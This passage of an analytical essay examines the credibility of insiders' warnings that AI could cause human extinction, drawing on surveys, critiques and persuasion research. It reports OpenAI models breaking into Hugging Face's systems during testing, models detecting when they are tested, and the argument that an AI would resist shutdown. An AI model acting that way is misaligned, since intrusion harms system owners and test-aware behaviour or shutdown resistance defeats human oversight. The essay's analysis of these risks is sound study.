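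Such an estimate is also very hard to test. If one researcher puts the risk at 10 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and the decade passes safely, an observer who initially considered them equally reliable should favour the second by only about 52 to 48. Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build such systems. If so, it hardly matters which researcher is right, but the argument depends on how much risk people should accept for the sake of AI's benefits, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

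What the probability refers to also matters. "Kill all humans" is clear, but Lambert complains that people mean very different things by "existential risk". He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously the chance that AI will cause disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Claims that AI will kill all humans, disempower them or cause a disaster need different evidence, and readers can infer little about the probability of one from a percentage given for another.

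Hinton's warning relied more on who he was. He had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and when he left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. An inventor who regrets his invention is testifying against his own interest, since he is talking down his own achievement. Hinton also offered a brief argument. He had expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did.

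Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. A grudge is therefore an unlikely explanation for his warning, but his departure also told the public little about how Google behaved. He weakened his regret about his work by consoling himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. If that is true, his regret gives a younger researcher no clear reason to act differently.

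Some researchers regret a habit of the field more than an invention. Andrew Barto is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He told Struckman and Kupiec that it used to be exciting when a system did something unexpected, but that it "doesn't seem so cool" once the system is available to the world. He cited Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose.

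### Colleagues' fears and the race

Insiders are better placed than outsiders to report what their colleagues believe. The day after Coxon posted, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". No outsider could have observed that, and a company's public statements might not reveal it.

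This kind of testimony is hard to check, because the speaker rarely says who the colleagues are. Marks does safety research, so the people he talks to may be more worried than the rest of the industry. Even an accurate report of what people believe doesn't show that they are right. Lambert accepts that the fear at AI companies is sincere, but he says that people there work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Insiders have often been right about how fast AI would improve, as he acknowledges. That record is a good reason to listen to their forecasts of capability, but it's less clear that it makes them reliable about extinction.

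Most people who warn about AI say that those who fear it keep building it because they are in a race. The pause letter described AI companies as being in an "out-of-control race", and *Pacing the Frontier* described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country. As boundary-work theory predicts, these texts place more blame on competition than on research. Because this explanation blames no one in particular, even a chief executive can sign such a statement.

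Insiders can witness much of the race between companies, such as deadlines and talk about competitors. But they can only infer that a rival would carry on if one company stopped, and everyone who uses that claim as a reason to continue helps make it true. Critics can also reply that pressure does not excuse anyone. Marks described the motive for racing less flatteringly by listing "commercial incentives" before the fear of irresponsible rivals.

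### What the warners ask for

The people who signed the Right to Warn letter made the narrowest request. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to give staff an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts.

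The signers had direct knowledge of the rules they worked under, and a journalist or a judge can read a contract. A listener could agree to every request and still think the idea of extinction absurd. But a right to speak doesn't by itself make any AI system safer, and it is useful only if employees have something to disclose. Companies can also answer that they need confidentiality to protect trade secrets and security.

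The pause letter asked for much more, and cited human cloning as a technology that society had held back. Like Berg's 1974 letter, it asked for a voluntary delay, but Berg and his colleagues were putting off their own experiments. Most of the people who signed the pause letter did not train large models, so they were asking others to stop. Musk was an awkward exception, because he was setting up his own AI company at the time. The pause did not happen, and the leading companies went on to train more powerful systems.

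The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition with no time limit. Like the biologists who warned about mirror life, its signers put the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology. Developers would have to wait for "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". A critic can ask who would certify the consensus, much as McCarthy asked who would apply Weizenbaum's principles. Superintelligence is also harder to identify than a mirror bacterium.

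### Coxon's thread, claim by claim

Coxon's seven posts use most of these arguments. The table sorts the main claims in the posts by how he could have known them.

| Claim | Kind | Support and difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| AI has made progress in hacking, in transforming whole fields and in acquiring power and resources | Witnessed | Outsiders can check much of this |
| Executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press | Witnessed | He names nobody |
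| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Inferred from what colleagues say | Hubinger and Marks confirm the belief, though not the exact date |
| Many at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff have but feel locked in a race | Inferred | He had long experience of OpenAI but only four months at Anthropic |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Inferred | He describes no particular act |
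| The attack on Hugging Face has made agreements between American companies to slow down more viable | Inferred | More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* shortly after it |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Forecast | He extends present progress into the future |
| AI could kill everyone | Forecast | He gives no account of how |
| The world is not on track to prevent a global race | Forecast | He offers no evidence in the thread |

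During testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The thread also contains value judgements that don't fit any of the three kinds. When Coxon wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", he was making a claim about who ought to decide, which could be right even if his forecasts are wrong.

His most serious accusation is that neither company is acting responsibly. The next day he told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). For Anthropic, then, the part about cutting corners is a forecast, although he wrote the accusation in the present tense, which might lead a reader to assume he had seen misconduct. A more charitable reading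 is that he thinks it irresponsible to build such systems at all under these conditions, which he had certainly seen both companies do.

Colleagues quickly backed up what Coxon said about their beliefs, but not in every detail. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct", but his own estimate covered the next ten years, while Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, less than half as far away. Marks wrote only that extinction "could happen in the next few years". The thread is also somewhat in tension with itself. If many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, then fewer of "the people building AI" earnestly expect a possible catastrophe than the phrase suggests.

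Coxon's denial that the thread was a "marketing stunt" is weak evidence on its own, because he has an interest in how people see his motives. He gave Axios better evidence when he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

In the same interview, he said that models detecting when someone is testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This first-hand observation would have strengthened the thread. Other laboratories can look for the same behaviour, and it matters for safety because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside one.

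Coxon mentioned agreements between American companies and a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, and he urged researchers to "call for different conditions". Forlini's (2026) complaint that Coxon never told people what to do is therefore not quite fair. But Coxon didn't say who would impose the ban or how long it should last, and he didn't suggest anything that the millions of readers who don't work at an AI company could do.

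The last of the three sentences in Hubinger's reply may be the most useful in the exchange. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to do so. Unlike his 10 per cent estimate, this describes the current state of work he helps to lead, so he is very well placed to know whether such a plan exists. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero could still believe him.

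## On what grounds do colleagues and critics reject the warnings?

Critics mostly make four complaints about these warnings: the speakers have the wrong expertise, they are a loud minority in their field, they are describing science fiction, and they are helping to sell the product. Only the science fiction complaint addresses the danger itself, while the others are about the speakers.

### The wrong kind of expert

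Many of the people who first made AI extinction a public topic did not build AI. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed such statements through the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced their influence on EU, British and US policy documents. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts" because they carried authority from one field into another. Their knowledge of AI was questionable. AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommended bringing them into policymaking.

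Even then there were exceptions, such as Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who was giving a similar warning in 2014. After 2023 the complaint no longer fitted the best-known speakers, including Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Two days after Coxon's thread, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

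The science writer Philip Ball argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he recalls that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball says he could have told that story himself, without any inside knowledge.

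Ball is right that Coxon's answer used nothing that only an insider would know. The spread of insiders' estimates is also a reason for doubt. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) sets Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the risk below 1 per cent. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that experts who disagree this much cannot all be roughly right.

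But anyone who dismisses Hinton's warnings on the grounds that building AI does not make him a good judge of its dangers has to dismiss LeCun's reassurance too, and Ball has never trained a large model. The complaint doesn't favour either side, and is a reason to examine the arguments instead of the speakers' prizes.

### A minority of the field

Other critics accept that the warners are experts but deny that they are typical. Their best evidence is a survey by a team at University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and obtained 4,260 usable responses, 4.3 per cent of the number invited. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey.

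They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. These are some of the results:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
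| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3 per cent of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk. This is good evidence that extinction is not what AI researchers mainly worry about, but a poor measure of how many take the possibility seriously. No worry reached 11 per cent, and bias and privacy were only about a point above existential risk, yet nobody would conclude from this that AI researchers dismiss privacy.

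The figure also depends on how the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control" and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) are separate categories, and adding both to existential risk would give as much as 8.4 per cent. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Combining categories also helps the critics' case, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of harmful or careless use.

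An earlier survey seems to contradict this one. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

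The two surveys measured different things, so both results could be true of the same people. A person's greatest worry depends on how severe, near and familiar a harm is, as well as how likely. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might still name misinformation, because it is happening now and her own work affects it, while another who puts it at 1 per cent might name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. People can also take a risk seriously without ranking it first, as most homeowners do when they insure against fire.

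O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Both points are fair, and a respondent who has never considered the question may write down a small round number. But O'Donovan's team at UCL has an outlook too, and each team asked the kind of question one would expect given its views. Ball reports that one member of the UCL team, Jack Stilgoe, has said talk of existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen for real dangers.

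People also choose whether to answer. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the 2023 question, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Respondents to an emailed survey are probably less self-selected than the audience at an evening event, but with response rates this low nobody can be sure.

The UCL results are weak evidence about the people Coxon was describing. Seventy-seven per cent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Karanam found about the same figure, 3 per cent, in industry, but most companies that employ AI researchers don't train leading models. The answers were also two years old when Coxon resigned.

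A third survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), received responses from 111 people, about 10 per cent of those emailed. Some 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that preserving itself and acquiring resources will help an AI achieve almost any goal. Those who knew the term less well were more likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

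The evidence that scepticism comes from ignorance is weak. The correlation between familiarity and opinion was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, and people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. In the same survey, 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, so many respondents accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. Field also gave each participant one of four passages at random, including extracts from Russell and from Bill Joy's Wired essay, and opinions barely moved. A short passage can teach only a little, but one would expect some effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism. The most worried participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so sceptics could accuse them of ignorance too.

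More recent evidence suggests wider unease. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could want this because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction. In 2024, 87 per cent of the UCL respondents had thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The two findings are compatible, because someone can think a technology is good on balance and still want it to arrive more slowly. But the newer finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few alarmists in the field are worried.

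### Science fiction

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) says that a superintelligence turning against its creators sounds like the plot of a blockbuster film. The resemblance proves nothing, since plenty of films are about real dangers such as wars and epidemics. More usefully, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work on technology assessment, reviewed the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research, found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones.

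Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers defined dangerous AI by qualities such as consciousness or sentience, without explaining how software would acquire them. Others calculated probabilities for events that have never happened. One gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive within a few years. Another suggested that AI agents built on language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make guesses look objective. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", David Brock's term for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible outcomes that governments should prioritise.

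Ignoring physical limits is a serious fault. Anyone who predicts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate should explain where the computers and electricity will come from. In one of the few papers to address these limits, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that they make runaway growth unlikely.

The review is less convincing as a verdict on the whole idea. Much of the debate about AI risk takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have missed the best arguments. Their account of the politics is also confused. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, although he had dismissed that risk in a widely read 2023 essay.

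The standard argument for the danger does not depend on machines being conscious. As Swoboda and colleagues present it, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may pursue a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Whatever the goal, the system cannot achieve it once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. If it has also become far more capable than people, it may succeed. Wiener's bottle factory illustrated the first step without a conscious machine.

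Some sceptics accept most of this but answer that people would have many chances to intervene. Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamperproof computer. The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on humans for power and chips until somebody had automated the entire economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would, by definition, plan and persuade better than people, so it could probably get what it needed. Their reply is close to circular, because they define a machine that can defeat any safeguard and then conclude that safeguards would fail. The dispute depends on whether such a machine is possible and how much notice people would get.

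The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of the reassurance that operators can switch an AI system off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball writes that the operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". The attack can therefore be explained without science fiction. But Wiener had already objected in 1960 that an off switch helps only an operator who knows in time that he should use it.

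The philosopher Huw Price offers a different reply that does not depend on showing that a catastrophe is likely. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday and address present risks. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) answered that people can worry about both. In a later version, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argued that the more damage a failure could do, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this principle when they test many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Price therefore thinks that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction needs extremely strong evidence, and that Nature's editors had no such evidence.

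Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that threatens the species. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 500,000 times higher. Even if the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be 500 times the limit. The argument also partly answers the complaint that such estimates are invented, because a critic who says that nobody can estimate the probability cannot also know that it is below one in 10 million.

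People can imagine any number of catastrophes, so Price needs a reason to single out one caused by AI. He relies mainly on the worries of leading scientists, and critics dispute how much weight those deserve. His principle also covers only when to pay attention, not what to do. Research and discussion take few resources, but a long halt to AI might delay treatments that would save many lives, so the people who need those treatments could also point to a large potential harm. Price had been academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he had an interest in the subject being taken seriously. His argument is a good answer to people who want the discussion to stop, but a government would need more to justify a ban.

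### A sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, introduced the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology and so advertises it. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds has accepted the company's boast about how well it works. Warnings about extinction are an obvious target for this complaint because they imply that AI is more powerful than any advertisement claims.

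Critics disagree about whether the warnings are intended to serve the industry's interests. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comes closest to alleging a plan. He compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the evidence. In his view, AI companies talked about future catastrophe to divert European politicians who were about to regulate present harms. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, since a machine able to end civilisation can presumably also handle everyday tasks. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but he too suspects that alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has accused AI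 companies of hype for years, nevertheless signed the 2023 pause letter. He thinks unreliable systems can be dangerous without being very intelligent.

If the warnings are a sales technique, most of them should come from people with something to sell. They should come when companies need money or face regulation, and the people giving them should not call for anything that would hurt sales. Investment should also rise afterwards, and the rise should not be due to better products.

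The charge that people issue warnings to promote their AI companies is a poor fit for those who resigned. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI shares. Most of the academics who signed the pause letter had no AI company to promote, though they might have had a different motive, such as attention or research money.

The charge of using fear to sell fits executives much better, since the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement but not the call for a pause. But Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon said that many executives tone down their fears for the press, whereas someone using fear to sell would play them up. Coxon is only one witness, but Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones supports his account.

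The timing of Coxon's post fits the charge, since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. But a sincere employee might also choose that moment, before new money and new shareholders made it harder to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that several chief executives began calling for a slowdown after his resignation. They may have been joining an alarm that had already spread. China suggested another possible motive when it called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

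Some warners want a six-month pause or a ban on superintelligence, either of which would cost AI companies a great deal. *Pacing the Frontier* is milder, but John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment on it that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Kayser-Bril objects that none of the executives who signed the pause letter then paused, which is a fair criticism of Musk but not of the academics.

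Two other facts count against the theory of a deliberate campaign. In 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues note, whistleblowers complained to American regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted its employees to advertise the danger would have little reason to do this. Serazio also studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The companies' advertisements offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters.

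There is little evidence on whether the warnings attract investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused this growth. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and also raised worries about extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but Serazio doesn't offer evidence that the warnings caused the investment either. He observes that hundreds of billions of dollars followed the 2023 warnings, but that money would probably have been invested without them. A better test would compare changes in AI companies' share prices just after prominent warnings with changes in those of similar firms.

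Kayser-Bril's claim about regulation is also doubtful. He notes that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and soon afterwards praised the industry's voluntary rules. But in 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which places extra duties on the most capable models. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Researchers have separately tested, in an experiment, whether extinction talk makes ordinary people care less about present harms.

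Ball's complaint about wording is better supported. Many news reports said the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", and a report on the incident that OpenAI commissioned from an outside agency described AI "agents" carrying out "workstreams" and "R&D projects". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told Ball that nobody framed the corporations as the principal investigators, with norms and ethics to follow. This language makes the product sound powerful and the company sound less responsible, whether or not anyone intended it.

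## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Audiences usually consider who is talking, which gives critics a reason to attack the people who warn about AI. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of experiments, found that a credible speaker is generally more persuasive than one with little credibility, although credibility can be a liability under some conditions. It is less obvious what makes an AI researcher credible, and whether resigning, staying or campaigning for a law helps.

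### Two reasons to discount a speaker

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. As Wood (1978) explains in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, participants read part of a campaign speech by a mayoral candidate, a lawyer who wanted to protect the river. He always took the same side, but the experimenters varied what participants knew about his past or his audience.

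| What participants learned | How they judged the lawyer |
|---|---|
| He used to work with environmental interests | Sincere, but with a one-sided view of the facts |
| He used to work with industrial interests | Less biased, and more persuasive |
| He was speaking to environmentalists and tourism businesses | Insincere, because he was saying what they wanted to hear |
| He was speaking to the company's workers | More sincere, and more persuasive |

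The first row is an example of knowledge bias and the third of reporting bias. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken explained the results by supposing that people ask why a speaker says what he does. If he would have said it anyway because of his career or his audience, they learn little about the river from it. But if both gave him reason to say the opposite, the most likely explanation left is that the facts convinced him.

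Testimony against interest works the same way. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read an argument about how much power the courts should have, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly uses this example to show that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

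The effect is less dependable than the criminal's success suggests. In her thesis, Wood retested the idea on 288 female students, who read two interviews with a student called Jim. In one he gave his views on free speech, and in the other he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side the reader opposed. When his view on pornography clashed with his view on free speech, readers thought him less biased and believed that factual evidence had influenced him more. But the overall effect on their own opinions was only marginally significant. Wood concludes that the surprising Jim was more persuasive than the predictable one, although one sentence in her results has the direction reversed, probably by mistake. Neither version differed reliably from a Jim whose views on free speech the readers did not know. A person whose warning defies expectations may therefore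 be more persuasive than a predictable one, but not much more persuasive than someone whose views the audience doesn't know.

Readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was surprising. Wood suggests that they had decided he was unbiased and saw less need to study what he said. But they did not think the topic very important. In 1975, Eagly and Chaiken used topics closer to students' lives, such as the job market they would soon face, and participants remembered more from the surprising speaker. So a resignation might lead people who already worry about AI to listen closely to the reasons for it, while others might accept the warning without studying those reasons.

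Audiences disagree about what AI researchers have to gain from warnings, so the same warning may surprise some people and not others. Someone who thinks that talk of danger hurts sales will treat a chief executive's warning as testimony against interest, while someone who has read about criti-hype will think it is advertising.

Resigning does more to counter a suspicion of reporting bias than one of knowledge bias, as with the three General Electric engineers. If listeners think that safety researchers already expect a catastrophe when they join AI companies, they won't be surprised when one resigns over it. Lambert makes this kind of accusation when he remarks on the "religious energy" at the companies. Parnas was harder to dismiss this way because his background would have led listeners to expect the opposite view. By this reasoning, the most persuasive person to warn about AI would be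 someone well known for doubting the danger who then changed his mind.

### Warning about a technology while building it

Executives who warn about AI but keep developing it can be accused of hypocrisy. Climate researchers face a similar accusation when they fly to a conference and tell the audience to fly less. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) measured how much a communicator's carbon footprint reduces the audience's support for climate policy.

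In one experiment, 3,646 Americans were asked to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised his listeners to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Afterwards, a member of the audience asked how much energy he used at home. In one version, he had a modest house and a low energy bill. In the other, he had a large house and a high bill, and had not bought efficient appliances or switched to green electricity. Participants were randomly assigned one version and one policy.

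On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher with the modest house scored 0.51 and the one with the large house scored 0.07. The same team found a similar gap in 2016, with scores of 0.55 and 0.00. These effects are large, but the scale exaggerates them. For one of its six items, participants rated whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, and they had just read whether it was.

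Support for the policy he recommended is a better measure, and hypocrisy damaged it much less than it damaged the speaker's own standing. The large house reduced support for five of the policies by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the drop was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Attari and colleagues think that credibility matters more than this, because people who found the researcher credible were far more likely to agree with him. Of the 81 participants who gave the carbon-tax advocate very high marks for credibility, 69 supported the tax, compared with four of the 34 who gave him very low marks. But people who already want a carbon tax probably find its advocates more credible, so this comparison can't show how many minds he changed. The drop of 0.2 points doesn't have that problem because it comes from random assignment.

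The team also tested whether a hypocrite can regain credibility. In a separate survey of 1,772 people, some participants read about a researcher who used to fly all over the world to give talks but now flew only twice a year. Participants found him about as credible as the researchers with low footprints in the 2016 study, and found one who had given up flying altogether similarly credible. They evidently judged the researcher by his current behavior.

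If this carries over to AI, people will forgive a researcher for having built dangerous systems once he stops, and Coxon's years at OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't count against him much. A chief executive who warns and keeps building is like the man with the large house. But that man offered no excuse, whereas people at AI companies say that less careful rivals would build the same systems without them. Listeners might accept that as a good reason or hear it as another sign of self-interest, and we can't tell which from the climate experiments.

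The participants were also unusual. Attari and colleagues recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the larger survey, their median age was 34, and about 40 per cent called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, while 14 per cent called themselves conservative or extremely conservative. A more conservative sample might not have changed the result much, because political orientation made almost no difference to the researcher's credibility once the team accounted for participants' beliefs about climate change.

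### Criticism from inside the group

An insider's warning also criticises a group, whose members have their own reasons to accept or resist it. Matthew Hornsey, a social psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues presented Australians with critical remarks about Australia. Participants took the same remarks better from another Australian than from a foreigner. Hornsey called this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

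Expertise does not explain why insiders' criticism is better received. In a later set of experiments, a foreign critic who had lived in Australia for years got no better a reception than one who had not. The reception depended on whether participants thought the critic cared about the group and wanted to improve it. So if outside experts on AI learn more about the companies, employees may still be no readier to listen to them.

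Hornsey and his collaborators tested several conditions under which members lose their advantage. People resist criticism from a member who seems to have little attachment to the group, and they resist it more from newcomers than from long-standing members. They are less tolerant of a member who takes the criticism to outsiders, and the advantage can disappear when the group is in open conflict with a rival.

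Coxon met most of these conditions. He was a recent recruit who had left, and he posted publicly while the companies were racing. Based on the experiments, we would expect his colleagues to respond coldly, but Hubinger and Marks publicly supported him within a day or so. They may have already agreed with him and needed no persuading. Any colleagues who resented the thread would also have had good reasons to keep quiet.

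These experiments measured how a group reacts to criticism of itself. Most people who read Coxon's thread do not work in AI and feel no loyalty to the field, so his membership in it matters to them only as a sign of what he knows and what he gave up. A warner who wants to change a company from within has reason to worry about seeming disloyal, but a visible break probably helps one who wants to convince voters.

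### Does advocacy damage a scientist's credibility?

Many scientists stay out of policy because they expect to lose credibility if they take sides. John Kotcher of George Mason University told Eos that scientific fields put "a lot of normative pressure" on their members to avoid anything that looks like advocacy. In 2017 he and his colleagues published an experiment on 1,235 American adults that tested whether this fear is justified. Each participant read one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from reporting a recent finding to urging a particular policy.

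PsyPost (2017) reported that five of the six posts did not harm the credibility of the scientist or his colleagues. The exception called for more nuclear power plants. A post calling for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants did no detectable damage, so people seem to have reacted more to the proposal than to the fact that a scientist made it.

Attari and colleagues found something similar with a different sample. Their researcher's credibility fell by about 0.07 points when he recommended nuclear power and 0.06 when he recommended stabilising the population, compared with 0.42 for the large house. In *Controversy matters*, a related study with some of the same researchers, Beall, Myers and colleagues compared scientists who gave only information with scientists who recommended controversial or uncontroversial solutions to problems such as flu and severe weather. Recommending a solution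 sometimes raised credibility and in one case lowered it. The effect depended largely on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

This is somewhat encouraging for AI researchers. A researcher who supports a popular safety rule probably risks little, though one who wants to ban superintelligence may lose listeners who dislike bans. But participants in Kotcher's experiment saw one Facebook post and no reply to it, and a scientist's credibility might not survive a sustained public attack. When Oppenheimer and Weizenbaum took positions on policy, powerful opponents spent months or years arguing publicly that they should not be believed.

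Self-criticism seems fairly safe too. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies, with 702 participants in total, in which researchers either did or did not criticise their own work and promise to reform it. Participants trusted the self-critical researchers more and found them more credible. The second study suggests that this difference was mainly a penalty for researchers who did not criticise themselves, rather than a reward for those who did.

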